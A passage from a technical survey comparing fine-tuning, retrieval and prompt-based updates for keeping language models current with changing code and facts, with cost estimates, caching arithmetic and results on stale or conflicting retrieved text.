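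A description in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can refer to it while writing each token of the program, and so can copy the argument from the description into the call. The model still has to work out how the description applies to the task, which may be why stronger models benefit more.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied the same difference with invented facts, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the model was given descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and then had to name the director of that film. It got nearly every question right with the whole training set in the prompt, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning, because it tended to pick names that had appeared as answers during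 training.

The prompt's advantage was smaller in a larger set of connected facts about invented categories, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model that has learned several related facts may be able to infer the answer from the others. Neither method did well when the training set contained only one fact about a category and answering the question took several steps of reasoning from that fact.

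Lampinen and colleagues then put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and fine-tuned on those as well. This closed most of the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the model with the facts in its prompt. For `send_report`, the additional examples could cover which function takes a `format`, what happens if a caller leaves it out, and how to correct an old script.

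### From new names to questions about the news

Research on general facts developed in a similar way. The *Dracula* question in the earlier comparison of distillation and fine-tuning comes from *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers also ran a harder test with 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about people, events and other subjects that first appeared in 2020 or 2021. Each sentence had a missing phrase, and they measured the model's perplexity on that phrase. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability.

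Fine-tuning GPT-Neo on a one-sentence definition of the subject reduced perplexity only from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt reduced it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped more when the missing phrase appeared word for word in the definition, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, but the prompt lowered it to 3.2. Putting the definition of a different subject in the prompt raised GPT-Neo's perplexity on the main test to 55.1. Irrelevant text in the prompt also appears to have hurt results for unchanged code in pandas and Poetry.

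In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared retrieval and fine-tuning on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They fine-tuned models on the text of Wikipedia articles, without questions and answers. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the same two methods and added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on questions with their answers. Their more than 10,000 questions cover events in 2024 and require combining several pieces of information.

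All the models in the table have about 7 billion weights, and all the questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Events and model | No update | Training on articles | Retrieval | Training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 87.5% | Not tested |
| 2023, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 58.5% | Not tested |
| 2023, Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 87.6% | Not tested |
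| 2024, Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| 2024, Llama 2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| 2024, Llama 2 Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

In both studies, retrieval did far better than training on the articles. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the more reliable choice. Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they also tested supervised fine-tuning, a different kind of training, and found it the most accurate.

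That training helped the model substantially on the test. Yang and colleagues split the event descriptions into passages of about 200 tokens and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and was tested on GPT-4's. It had therefore practised on questions about the same passages, much as the models in *CodeUpdateArena* had practised on tasks about the same change.

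The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options. The retrieval models had to answer with a letter after three examples in the prompt, and two of them had no training in following instructions. Results on QASC, an existing set of science questions that did not depend on recent events, suggest that this mattered, since supervised fine-tuning also scored higher there, at 78% to 87% against about 60% to 76% for retrieval. Some of the lead on the 2024 events therefore probably came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than from learning about the events. Yang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training the retrieval models on questions about other events.

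The test may also have been easier for retrieval than its multi-step questions suggest. Each question came from a single short passage, so retrieving that passage could provide the facts for every step. Real questions may need facts from several documents.

Ovadia and colleagues improved training on articles by having GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each passage. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases in the training set. Mistral reached 50.4% with the original text alone and 58.8% with all ten paraphrases, still far below its 87.5% with retrieval. Paraphrases repeat a fact in different words without showing how to use it, so they offer less than the reversals and conclusions that Lampinen and colleagues added.

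### Can a model use a fact that it can repeat?

A model can score well on multiple-choice questions about new knowledge and still fail to use it. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested this with comparisons of cancer treatments, such as a finding that one drug combination works less well than another for a certain cancer. They updated five models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 283 findings published from 2025 onwards, in weekly batches. They then asked the models about each finding in five ways, from the original question to an open request for a treatment recommendation.

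The table shows the average change in score across the five models, in percentage points. The fine-tuning column gives results for SEEKR, a method that includes replay, and the retrieval column gives results for BM25, a standard keyword search. For the last column, the researchers put the correct research abstract in the prompt themselves.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Keyword retrieval | Correct abstract in the prompt |
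|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | +64 | +11 | +28 |
| Same question, reworded | +51 | −1 | +19 |
| Treatments in reverse order | +27 | 0 | +23 |
| Open comparison question | −1 | +1 | +19 |
| Treatment recommendation | 0 | 0 | +40 |

A test with only the original question would make fine-tuning look much better than putting the abstract in the prompt. But on the treatment recommendation, which is closest to how a doctor might use the information, the abstract added 40 points and fine-tuning added nothing. A language model graded the open answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two clinicians.

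Knowledge added by fine-tuning also faded. Although SEEKR uses replay, its average gain was about 51 points on findings from the latest batch but only 30 on those from earlier batches.

Some facts that a model can recall are more useful for learning than others. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models to match familiar subjects with arbitrary animals, following a relation the models already knew. For example, a model that learns to match Paris with "crab" should also match Munich with "crab" if the relation puts the two cities in the same group. Across 11 models and 70 relations, success depended less on whether the model could recall the original facts than on how easily a linear calculation could extract the relation from its internal state.

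### Handing over the text or searching for it

The *MedKIT* table also shows why results "with the update in the prompt" aren't all comparable. Supplying the correct abstract improved every score, while keyword retrieval with BM25 helped only with the original question. BM25 included the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models also had trouble using the documents it retrieved.

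*CodeUpdateArena* also put the right documentation in the prompt, so its prompt scores don't include retrieval errors. *NovelAPIBench* measured the effect of retrieval for code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.4% of tasks when the prompt contained everything about the right function, but only 51.0% when a retriever chose five passages from a larger collection. Even on tasks where the retriever found the right function, the score was 6.4 points lower than when the text was supplied directly. The retriever may have found only part of the information, or the other results may have distracted the model.

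Retrieval was unusually easy in Ovadia and colleagues' test because each question came from one passage in the collection. This helps explain how two of their models reached almost 88%. The supervised models in Yang and colleagues' study retrieved nothing at test time, so their lead over retrieval reflects the retriever's mistakes as well as any difference in how the models used the facts.

### Does it help to combine retrieval and fine-tuning?

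Ovadia and colleagues found that combining fine-tuning with retrieval did worse than retrieval alone. With retrieval, Mistral scored 87.5% before fine-tuning and 83.0% after training on the paraphrases. Llama 2, also with retrieval, scored 58.5% before fine-tuning, 52.0% after training on the paraphrases, and 32.6% after training on only the original articles.

*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a large industrial study presented at the software engineering conference FSE, found the opposite. The researchers used 120,000 files of private C++ code from the Tencent department that runs the messaging service WeChat, both as training data and as the collection to search. Six models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, received 20 lines from other files and had to write the next line exactly as the developer had. The table gives the average share of correct lines over 50,000 tests.

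| Retrieval method | Original models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 44.2% |
| UniXcoder, by meaning | 41.6% | 52.1% |
| CoCoSoDa, by meaning | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| BM25, by keyword | 53.8% | 57.4% |

Retrieval with BM25 beat fine-tuning for all six models, and combining the two worked best. Fine-tuning helped more when the retriever was weaker, adding more than 10 points with UniXcoder but less than 4 with BM25. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' average HumanEval score from 44.7% to 34.0%, so the combination may be worse for a team that uses the same model for other programming work.

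The choice of text to retrieve mattered as much as the search method. The original models scored only 27.0% when given retrieved definitions of the functions that the code called. Similar code was more useful, probably because it often contained a line much like the missing one. This fits the finding in *NovelAPIBench* that usage examples helped more than signatures, although completing one line rewards copying more than most programming tasks do.

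The training task may explain why combining retrieval with fine-tuning helped at Tencent and hurt in the study of current events. Wang and colleagues trained their models to continue Tencent's code and tested them on the same task. Ovadia and colleagues trained theirs to continue encyclopedia articles but tested them on multiple-choice questions. That training taught the models few new facts and may have made them worse at answering from retrieved text.

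The Tencent result is about adapting a model to private code, not keeping it current. All the files came from one snapshot, so no test required a model to replace an old call with a new one. For code that keeps changing, *NovelAPIBench* suggests a different combination of fine-tuning and prompting. When the prompt contained information about the function being tested, fine-tuning on tasks about other functions raised the score from 71.3% to as much as 85.3%. Without that information, the fine-tuned models solved at most 2.3% of the tasks. The training improved how well the model used the prompt, so a team might not have to repeat it after every change.

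## How many changes fit in a prompt, and when is training cheaper?

A team that keeps its model frozen pays to send the same updates again with every question. Three things limit how many updates it can send: the size of the context window, the price and delay of the extra tokens, and the drop in accuracy when most of the prompt is irrelevant to the question.

Suppose 400 files have changed since the model was trained on the repository, and each has a summary of about 100 tokens. Together, the summaries take up 40,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra's context window has room for 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, so more than 9,000 such summaries would fit.

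Raw diffs reach the limit much sooner. All 400 fit only if they average less than about 2,300 tokens each. The open-source changes that Raj and colleagues summarised averaged about 5,800 tokens, although each of those changes may cover several files. At that size, 400 diffs would take 2.3 million tokens, more than twice what the model accepts.

### What do the extra tokens cost?

With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's internal state after the model processes the start of a prompt, and charges much less to reuse that state than to process the same text again. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the cost of storing text as 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal input price for an hour.

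The table gives the cost of the updates, excluding the question and the answer. It assumes five-minute caching and 2,000 tokens per raw diff, so that all the diffs fit in the prompt. The Claude prices are from December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra prices are from September, before the release of GPT-6.2.

| Updates in the prompt | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
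| Ten most relevant summaries | 1,000 | $0.008 | $0.002 | $0.01 |
| All 400 summaries, no caching | 40,000 | $0.32 | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| All 400 summaries, stored in the cache | 40,000 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| All 400 summaries, read from the cache | 40,000 | $0.008 | $0.004 | $0.04 |
| All 400 raw diffs, no caching | 800,000 | $6.40 | $1.60 | $16.00 |

The raw diffs are especially expensive on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's per-token rates for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 don't change with prompt length.

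On Fable 5.2, reading all 400 summaries from the cache costs the same as sending ten fresh ones, because cached tokens cost a fortieth as much. The team also has to pay to fill the cache, and to refill it when it expires. If 20 questions arrive within one five-minute period, the average cost is about $0.028 per question. With one-hour caching and 100 questions in the hour, it is about $0.014. A team that asks one question an hour would pay less without caching, at $0.32 per question.

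The order of the prompt also affects how much caching helps. Shepard (2026) explains in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* that the state a model stores for a token depends on all the tokens before it. If someone edits the first summary in the list, the stored state for everything after it is out of date. A team can therefore reuse more of the stored state by putting the list before the question and adding new summaries at the end of the list. Caching helps much less when a retriever picks a different ten summaries each time.

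Longer prompts also delay the answer, because the model has to process the whole prompt before producing the first word, though caching avoids most of that work.

### Does a longer prompt make the answers worse?

Early research on long prompts focused on where the relevant text appears. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were most accurate when that text was near the beginning or end of the prompt. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle.

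Newer experiments suggest that the content of the extra text matters more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Four of them kept 97% to 100% accuracy with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and one of those, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so with up to 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost most of its accuracy when a few sentences contradicted the evidence. Over 126,473 trials, the amount of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in lost accuracy, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

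Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It scores how well each one matches what the model is working on and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Adapted from Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, the share that goes to the right summary is:

```
share = S_right / (S_right + S_rest)
```

*S_right* is the total weight of the tokens in the right summary, and *S_rest* is the total weight of all other tokens. In an invented example, the right summary has a weight of 10 and each of 399 irrelevant ones has a weight of 0.01. The right summary then gets 10/14, or about 71% of the attention. If ten of the others describe similar functions and have a weight of 8 each, its share drops to about 11%, even though the prompt is the same length.

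*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that length had little effect on how well models processed many items in one prompt, even when each item was padded with irrelevant text from about 136 to 326 tokens.

Losses are larger with realistic documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on prompts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5, and one model lost nothing. Most models also made up more answers about things that were not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. The longer prompts probably also contained more competing material, so the study can't separate the effect of that material from the effect of length.

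The effect also varies between models in programming. In *FronTalk* (2026), models built websites over conversations that could exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled these fairly well, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns. In a test on 12 conversations, limiting Claude Sonnet 4's context window, even to 10,000 tokens, could improve its results. These models are much older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, whose results may decline less.

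Many change summaries describe similar functions in the same repository, so they are not neutral filler. Shepard's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closest to this situation. The model received a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact, along with many one-sentence updates. Only one update corrected that fact, and the rest revised other facts of the same kind. The questions required the model to combine two facts, and Shepard counted only those it answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one.

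With only the correction in the prompt, the model answered 34% of these questions correctly. With 512 updates it answered 9% correctly, and most of the drop came between 8 and 64 updates. Adding the same amount of text that revised nothing lowered accuracy far less. When a retriever selected only the top-ranked updates from the 512, the model answered 23.5% correctly.

On questions about a single fact, the score rose 16.7 points as the number of updates went from one to 32, then levelled off. Shepard did not establish why it rose. Shepard recommends keeping no more than a few dozen updates in the prompt. For the 400-file repository, that favours a short selection of summaries over the full list, even when caching makes their prices equal, provided the retriever finds the right ones.

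### What if the same file changes several times?

Suppose one developer renames the `format` argument of `send_report` to `file_type` on Thursday, and another removes the argument on Friday. If the team saves a summary of each day's changes, it now has three summaries for `notify/mail.py`, and the first two describe calls that no longer work.

Sharma and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the learned and current snapshots, so each file needs just one summary of its net change. By Friday, that summary would cover the file's move but not the argument. However, their pipeline has to rewrite the summary each time the file changes, and the diffs tend to grow, which makes the program more likely to cut off the end.

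Rewriting a summary also invalidates the cached text after it. A team that relies on caching could add new summaries at the end during the day and merge them overnight. Until the merge, each new summary needs a date and should state clearly which earlier summary it replaces.

If each summary covers only one day's changes, the team has to merge summaries by function or by fact, because keeping only the newest summary for each file would drop changes that still apply. For example, a Wednesday edit to another function in `notify/mail.py` doesn't replace Tuesday's change to `send_report`. In Shepard's test with 512 updates, keeping only the newest version of each fact raised the score from 9% to 22%.

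Sorting the updates without removing any helped less. In a separate test with facts that had changed five times, putting the newest updates first scored 19.7%, compared with 15.5% for sorting by relevance. All versions of a fact are equally relevant to a question about it, so relevance can't identify the current one.

The team can remove a summary from the list when the file returns to its old state. If developers delete a file, its entry in the alias map may be enough to replace the summary. Otherwise the list keeps growing until a full refresh, when the team can empty it. For a public library, switching to a general-purpose model with a later training cutoff can take the place of a refresh, but the team should check that the model has learned the changes before discarding the summaries.

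### When does a training run pay for itself?

Training removes the updates from the prompt, so the simplest estimate divides the cost of training by the prompt cost saved on each question:

```
N = training cost / (update tokens per question × price per token)
```

*N* is the number of questions at which the two methods cost the same. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same base model, so this example uses Qwen3-8B, which a team can train. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million training tokens on Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines.

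Suppose the team trains on 2,000 new examples, five for each changed file, and replays 2,000 old ones. With 300 tokens per example and two passes, the run processes 2.4 million tokens, and the training itself costs only $1.06. Training can also be quick, since each of Wolf and colleagues' updates took about 17 minutes.

The examples cost more. If Sonnet 5.5 reads 400 files of 5,000 tokens each and writes 2,000 questions and answers of 100 tokens each, the input costs $4 and the output costs $2, or half that through Anthropic's slower batch service. Someone also has to check that the updated model still answers old questions correctly. Two hours of a developer's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $200, far more than everything else.

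The table shows how many questions it takes to recover these costs. It assumes prompts for the small model cost $0.10 per million tokens, or $0.01 when cached. OpenAI charges those rates for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. The cached figures leave out the cost of filling the cache.

| Updates that training replaces | Training only ($1.06) | With new examples ($7.06) | With two hours of checking ($207.06) |
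|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summaries | 10,600 | 71,000 | 2.1 million |
| All 400 summaries, cached | 2,600 | 18,000 | 520,000 |
| All 400 summaries, no caching | 260 | 1,800 | 52,000 |

The team has to reach that number before the next training run. If 200 developers each ask 20 questions a day, they ask 20,000 in a five-day week. If the team trains weekly and fully automates the checks, training would be cheaper than sending the whole list but more expensive than sending ten summaries. With two hours of manual checking each week, training would be more expensive than either.

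A fine-tuned model can also cost more to run. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned o4-mini, a model from April 2025. GPT-6 Sol, which is much newer, costs $2 and $10. For a 500-token question with a 300-token answer, the fine-tuned model costs $0.0068, while GPT-6 Sol costs $0.0060 even with ten summaries in the prompt. In this example, the team would never recover the training cost of $100 per hour, however many questions developers ask.

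When input prices fall, a training run has to replace more prompts to pay for itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an input price 20% below that of Fable 5.1, which would raise the number of prompts needed by 25%.

None of these figures accounts for wrong answers. For changed code in pandas, prompt updating was far more accurate than fine-tuning, and saving a hundredth of a cent on the prompt is worth little if a wrong answer leads a developer to open the wrong file.

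### Can a frozen model store updates in advance?

Some methods keep the base model frozen and prepare the updates in a form it can use without processing the text again. The simplest form is the saved state behind prompt caching, which has an entry for every token. A cartridge is a smaller state trained to imitate the full one, and it takes much more computation to make. Shepard calls both precomputed memories and tests how well a team can build, combine and correct them, again mostly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

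To produce a saved state, the model has to read nearly all the material together. When it processed a text in separate pieces, it needed to see 82% to 92% of the text during preparation to get most of the benefit on questions that connected two facts. It answered 20% to 51% of those questions correctly when the pieces were prepared in isolation, and at least 98.5% when it read everything together. So a team can't simply prepare each changed file separately and join the results.

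Cartridges reduced accuracy even when used one at a time. On questions about fictional patients' medical records, the model scored 78% with the full record in its prompt and 55% with a cartridge about a tenth as long.

Loading several cartridges at once lowered performance by 3.75 points with two, 16.9 with four and 26.25 with eight, though the drop with two could be chance. About half of the loss with eight occurred because each cartridge included its own marker for the start of a text, when the input should contain only one. Removing the extra markers reduced the loss to 12.5 points. Each question concerned a single patient, so the remaining loss probably came from interference between the records.

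The alternative is to keep one cartridge and train it further as new material arrives. Shepard did this 13 times, adding one patient's record each time, with different amounts of replay. The table shows the cost of the last update and the accuracy after it.

| Method | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | 35.0% |
| New record only | 0.34 | 37.5% |
| New record and half of the old examples | 2.62 | 51.8% |
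| New record and all of the old examples | 5.35 | 52.5% |
| New cartridge trained from scratch | 5.03 | 46.4% |

The test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so the last three results may be equivalent. The low-compute updates without replay were barely better than no updates. Keeping a cartridge current therefore involves much the same trade-off as fine-tuning. The team has to spend compute training on old material again or accept that the cartridge will lose it.

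Shepard also tried leaving the old memory alone and adding corrections. Writing a single correction into a saved state worked about as well as pasting it into the prompt, with 34% of answers correct in both cases. With 512 updates, the saved state's accuracy fell to 1.6%.

The wording of a correction mattered much more than how the model received it. When a single correction named the question it answered, the model used it 93% of the time. For `send_report`, such an update might begin "To email a user a report, call...". But when the update named the question and gave a false value, the model still adopted that value 88% of the time, so it would probably also adopt an error made by the program that writes these updates.

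TokenMem gives retrieved text its own attention channel, so that it doesn't compete with the rest of the prompt. The frozen model processes the text separately, and a small adapter with 3 to 7 million weights feeds the result into each layer. Developers train the adapter once and can then change the stored texts freely. On science questions where the text contradicted the model's own knowledge, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B followed the text 83.5% of the time with TokenMem, compared with 19.1% with ordinary retrieval. On news questions without a conflict, however, TokenMem was less accurate, at 88.4% compared with 96.6% for ordinary retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B followed conflicting medical texts less often with TokenMem than with ordinary retrieval. The comparison also put ordinary retrieval at a disadvantage, because the researchers compressed its texts to 64 tokens.

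*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stores new facts as question-answer pairs outside a frozen model. A gate checks whether a stored answer fits the developer's question, and the system copies the answer if it does. Adding a fact requires no training, and the first word of the answer arrives about three times sooner than with ordinary retrieval. Preparing the system took about 1,800 GPU-hours, but this is done only once. Copying works for a question such as "Which file sends reports?", but it can't produce a call to `send_report` that fits the variables in a new program.

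## What happens when retrieval misses a change or returns an outdated one?

Retrieving only a few updates keeps the prompt short and free of distracting text, but only if the retriever picks the right ones. For a question about changed code, the prompt may contain the new text, an outdated one, both, or neither. Outdated texts build up easily. For example, a collection may hold both Monday's documentation of `send_report` and Tuesday's change summary, or several daily summaries of the same file.

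Overall accuracy on changed code is the accuracy in each of these cases, weighted by how often the case occurs:

```
accuracy = f_new × A_new  +  f_none × A_none  +  f_old × A_old  +  f_both × A_both
```

Each *f* is the share of questions that fall into a case, and each *A* is the model's accuracy on those questions. The four shares add up to one. Even *A_new* is usually below 100%, partly because a model can answer from its stored knowledge when the prompt contains the right update.

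### What models do with an old signature

In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini on 17 changes to function signatures from five Python repositories (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich). For each change, the model had to complete a short piece of code that called the changed function. The prompt contained the function as it was after the change, the version from one commit earlier, both versions or neither.

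| Version in the prompt | Qwen: current call | Qwen: old call | GPT-4.1 mini: current call | GPT-4.1 mini: old call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old only | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Both | At most 13 | 4 | At most 12 | 5 |

Accuracy was close to zero with either the old version alone or no version, but the errors differed. With no version, the models mostly wrote calls that matched neither signature, while with the old version they wrote calls that would have been correct one commit earlier. In 22 of the 28 old calls, the model left out a new argument, the same mistake as writing `send_report(user)` on Tuesday.

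Including the new version alongside the old one prevented most of the old calls, and the order of the two made no overall difference. GPT-4.1 mini failed on the same five functions in both orders. Qwen failed on four functions in each order, but on only two functions in both.

These rates are rough because they come from only 17 functions. The 95% interval is 66% to 97% for Qwen's 15 old calls and 53% to 90% for GPT-4.1 mini's 13. Qwen's perfect score with the new version partly reflects selection, because the researchers had dropped two of the original 19 functions after Qwen failed on them with the right text. When they later ran Qwen on all 19, it got 18 right with the new version and made 15 old calls with the old one. A pattern matcher scored the calls and may have missed some valid ones.

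The prompt also had no dates or commit numbers to show which version was current, and it included an instruction to use the retrieved code. In earlier trials, strong models could ignore misleading text when the task named the intended function or library version. The results therefore show how outdated text can affect a model when nothing in the prompt identifies it as outdated, but not how often this happens in practice.

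Qwen's scores show how the formula works. Suppose that, out of 100 questions about changed functions, the retriever finds only the new text for 50, nothing for 10, only the old text for 15 and both for 25. The number of correct answers is then at most:

```
50 × 17/17  +  10 × 1/17  +  15 × 0/17  +  25 × 13/17  ≈  70
```

About 19 of the other answers would contain the old call.

Accuracy without retrieved text depends on what the model already knows. Weng and colleagues' models had apparently never learned most of these functions. A model that Sharma and colleagues had fine-tuned on the older snapshot would answer from that snapshot instead, so failing to retrieve an update would often produce a stale answer too.

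### Why does search return old text?

Meaning-based search relies on an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder gives texts about the same subject similar lists. The retriever then compares the question's list *q* with each stored list *t*, usually by cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)
```

This formula does not include the date the text was written, so the date could affect the result only through the embedding. *TEMPS* (2026) notes that the usual encoders are not trained to distinguish between times. Descriptions of `send_report(user)` and `send_report(user, format)` have nearly the same subject, so both score highly for a question about the function. Keyword search has the same weakness because the descriptions share most of their words.

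*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives an example from the documentation of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. A question about one function in version 15.14.0 retrieved passages about versions 14, 15 and 16, which gave contradictory information about whether the function was experimental, stable or deprecated.

Many systems add a re-ranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved texts by relevance. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one correct passage and fifty wrong ones from Wikipedia, all with visible dates. Of the wrong passages that a re-ranker placed above the correct one, between 84.5% and 98.3% were outdated. The others were current but did not answer the question. The share depends partly on how many of the fifty were outdated,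 but visible dates were not enough to stop re-rankers from placing outdated passages above the correct one.

Favouring recent texts can worsen the ranking for facts that have not changed. One date-aware method raised the ranking score on changed facts from 62.4 to 77.8 out of 100, but lowered it on unchanged facts from 60.9 to 40.3. An and colleagues did better by searching for good instructions for the re-ranker. One set scored 77.7 on changed facts and 61.0 on unchanged ones.

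*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) found a similar problem with 130 values that had changed in software projects. Sorting the retrieved statements by date almost eliminated old values from the answers, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8%, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. The newest statements were often about something else and probably pushed the relevant one out of the prompt.

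Retrieval is harder still when a developer's question uses an old name. The alias map can translate `mail.py` into `notify/mail.py`, but it covers only files. If somebody renames `send_report` to `deliver_summary`, a question about `send_report` will match the old documentation better than the new. *CLARC* (2026) found that leading code-search models did much worse when uninformative names replaced the originals in C and C++ code, because the models relied on names more than on what the code did. Real renames usually keep some of the meaning, so they should cause a smaller loss.

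### Questions that never lead to a search

Sharma and colleagues' system retrieves summaries for every question. But coding agents often decide when to look something up, and they have no reason to search without some sign that something has changed.

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) argue in *LibEvoBench* that outdated knowledge rarely comes with such a warning. They tested 13 models on about 124,000 questions covering 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had no tools and answered from the prompt and their stored knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on functions that stayed the same across versions and 86.1% on functions that changed or existed in only some versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2% and 68.9%. Accuracy on the changing functions was lowest for the newest library versions.

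When models chose the wrong function, they often picked a familiar one that existed in most versions. Such a call can run without an error even though the task needs a different one. The old call `send_report(user)` would also run if `format` had a default value, so nothing would prompt the agent to search. Cipollone and colleagues measured the gap in models' knowledge but did not test agents that could search, so their results don't show how often an agent would notice the gap.

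Telling the models which library version to use did not improve their choice of function. Adding a description of the function they needed, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. A version number therefore seems to be of little use to a model working from memory, although it can help a retriever choose the right text.

Retrieving for every question avoids this problem, but it adds change summaries to prompts about unchanged code, where they lowered accuracy for pandas and Poetry. A program could instead search whenever a task involves a function that has changed since the model's snapshot, whether or not the model outputs a search request.

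### When the old and new texts both arrive

Weng and colleagues' models usually chose the new function signature when given both the old and new ones. This choice is relatively easy because the two snippets describe the same function and differ visibly. Choosing is harder when a new text makes an old one wrong without mentioning it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In one, the user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. For each history, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the change, such as planning a week of commuting.

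The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall with the history in its prompt, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. In the easier half of the histories, where both statements were about the same thing, Gemini recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked directly, but it rejected the outdated assumption in only 30% of the questions that contained one. A developer makes such an assumption by asking for "a script that calls `send_report(user)` for every customer" after that call has changed.

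LightMem, a memory system that ran on the older GPT-4o mini, often answered incorrectly even when it retrieved the new statement. It retrieved that statement for 78% of the direct questions and those with an outdated assumption, and for 68% of the ordinary requests. In those cases, it still gave wrong answers to 56% of the direct questions, 99% of those with an outdated assumption and 79% of the ordinary requests. LightMem also rarely resolved the conflict when it stored a new statement. It retrieved the old statement in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those as needing an update.

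The effect of an outdated text also varies with model size. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented tasks such as booking a meeting room. When an outdated note was the only source, all four models followed it at least 92% of the time. When the notes contained both the old room and the right one, the two smaller models chose the old room half the time, and the two larger models almost never did.

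In another set of tasks, the prompt always included a current calendar entry with the right room. Adding a simple outdated note misled the smallest model 19% of the time and the others almost never. Other versions made the note look more credible, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the models followed the note 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from smallest to largest.

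Even a date one day later caused a sharp rise. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false ones misled them more. An index could create false dates by labeling old documentation with the day it was indexed instead of the day it was written. The largest Qwen3 model tested is still small, so the results don't show whether today's strongest models would make the same mistake.

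Retrieval is not the only source of outdated text either, since an application may include an old instruction file in every prompt.

### Labelling versions

Labels in the index can control what the retriever returns, and labels in the prompt can help the model choose among the results.

Huwiler and colleagues built a system that labels each indexed passage with its document and version, and stores records of what changed between versions. It takes the changes from a changelog, or has a language model describe them if there isn't one. When a question names a version, the system searches only the passages with that label. On 100 questions about software documentation, it scored 90% with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, the scores were 100% and 55%. With the much weaker Llama 3 8B,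 the overall score rose only from 47% to 55%.

These documents had release numbers, and the questions often included one. But a developer who asks how to call `send_report` usually means the current version without saying so. Searches of a repository index should therefore use the current snapshot unless the developer asks about an earlier one.

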